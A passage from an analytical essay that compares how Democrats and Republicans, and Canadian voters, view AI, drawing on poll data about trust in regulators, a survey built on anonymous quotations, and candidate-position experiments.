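Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, although Kahan's theory of cultural cognition suggests that people who dislike government control of industry would be relaxed about it. People's values seldom change much in two or three years, so values can explain the later reversal only if AI came to mean something different to them. That may have happened. Gerzema says Big Tech had a more left-wing image for a decade, but every AI company in his poll except Anthropic has since shifted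 to the right. A conservative who linked AI in 2021 with companies that had banned Trump from social media might link it in 2026 with an industry that Trump supports.

Trust in whoever would regulate AI changed even more clearly. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop it responsibly. These are the shares with little or no confidence:

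| | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Trump between the two surveys. Americans generally trust the federal government more when their own party holds the White House, and this seems to hold for AI too. Trust in other regulators followed a different pattern. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33 percent trusted the EU and 54 percent trusted the United States.

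Such differences can produce different levels of worry even when people agree about the technology. Suppose two voters both think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. One expects the government to catch 60 percent of such flaws, so she puts the remaining risk at 8 percent. The other expects it to catch 30 percent, so she puts the risk at 14 percent. If a new president took office and the two voters swapped opinions of the government, their levels of worry would swap as well, even though their views of AI had not changed.

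This explanation fits the order of events better than values alone do. Republicans worried more under Biden, the parties were level a few months after Trump took office, and Democrats worried more in the second year of his term. It does not explain why concern among Democrats rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while their party was in power. Concern among Republicans rose by about as much, so both were probably reacting to something else, most likely the arrival of ChatGPT.

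The changes in trust may partly reflect bias. Democrats who wanted strict rules had good reason to lose confidence, because the administration openly opposed such rules. The rise in Republicans' confidence is harder to explain. More than half of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so one might expect an administration that resisted regulation to disappoint them. Some may have taken "effectively" to mean "lightly", but others probably trusted the government more just because Trump ran it.

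Trust therefore seems to best explain why the parties changed places, and leaders' cues may have widened the gap during 2026. But none of these polls measured whether people believed a particular announcement, such as Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Someone can believe a capability announcement and still oppose regulation. The polls show that Democrats and Republicans have different attitudes to AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the two groups judge the same AI news differently.

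### Tests with quotations and candidates

A party-cue experiment would give everyone the same statement about AI and vary at random which politicians endorsed it. Researchers have done this on other subjects. In 2017 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Trump supported a liberal version of a policy and others that he supported a conservative version. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they thought he held. But in a 2011 study John Bullock found that when people learned enough about a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as their party's position did.

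AI research has come close to testing whether a party's endorsement can change what people believe AI can do, but has not quite done so. The registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, planned for August to November 2026, asks some participants to think about their economic identity before they divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. It varies the identity people have in mind, but not the party endorsing a view. According to the University at Albany's *Study* (2026), Seulki Lee-Geiller examined how opinions about AI in election campaigns depend on which party people think is using it. That could reveal a double standard about campaigning, but not whether a party can change beliefs about AI's capabilities.

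The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*. They showed registered voters quotations from five public figures without naming the speakers:

| Speaker | Main point of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should use moral judgement | 60% |
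| Josh Hawley | AI harms workers and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, an AI investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The quotations were anonymous, so the test measured the appeal of the messages, not the influence of the speakers. It can't show whether Republicans would have agreed more with Sacks if they had known he worked for Trump. Naming the speakers for a randomly chosen half of the voters would have tested the effect of such cues.

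The ranking also depends on the choice of quotations. Few people would disagree with the Pope's appeal for moral judgement, while Andreessen's claim is extreme. Hawley's quotation is a fairer comparison with Andreessen's because both are sweeping, and Hawley's criticism won by 12 points. The institute had an interest in such a result because it had campaigned against "preemption", a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone say they worked to keep the wording neutral and that some participants accused them of favouring the AI industry. These complaints show that those participants disliked AI, but they are weak evidence that the questions were fair.

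Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment. They told each person that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres. People said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. In the states where Trump had done best, Republican candidates who supported limiting state regulation lost support even among voters aligned with their own party.

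This measures how a position on AI changes opinions of a candidate, whereas a party-cue experiment would measure how a candidate changes opinions of AI. It is still evidence against the idea that Republicans will accept whatever their leaders propose. But Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people often misjudge what would change their vote. They overstate their findings when they write that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", because by their own account Republican-aligned voters in Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

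### Evidence from Canada

Most research on parties and AI concerns the United States. One exception is a survey of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) describes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. The researchers asked whether AI would help or replace workers, and how it would affect prices and the quality of products. They used a statistical method to sort participants with similar patterns of answers into four groups, ranging from strong supporters to people who saw AI as a serious threat.

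Supporters preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining, while those who felt threatened preferred to slow or prevent job losses. The groups also differed in their political preferences. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. However, a single survey cannot show whether people took their beliefs about AI from a party or chose a party that fit the beliefs they already held.

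Comparing Canada and the United States over time could help separate the explanations. Canada had a Liberal government when Trump returned to power in 2025. If people worry more about AI when they distrust the government that would regulate it, Canadian Conservatives should have remained more worried than Liberals while American Republicans became calmer. If conservative values make people relaxed about AI companies, Conservatives and Republicans should both worry less than their opponents.
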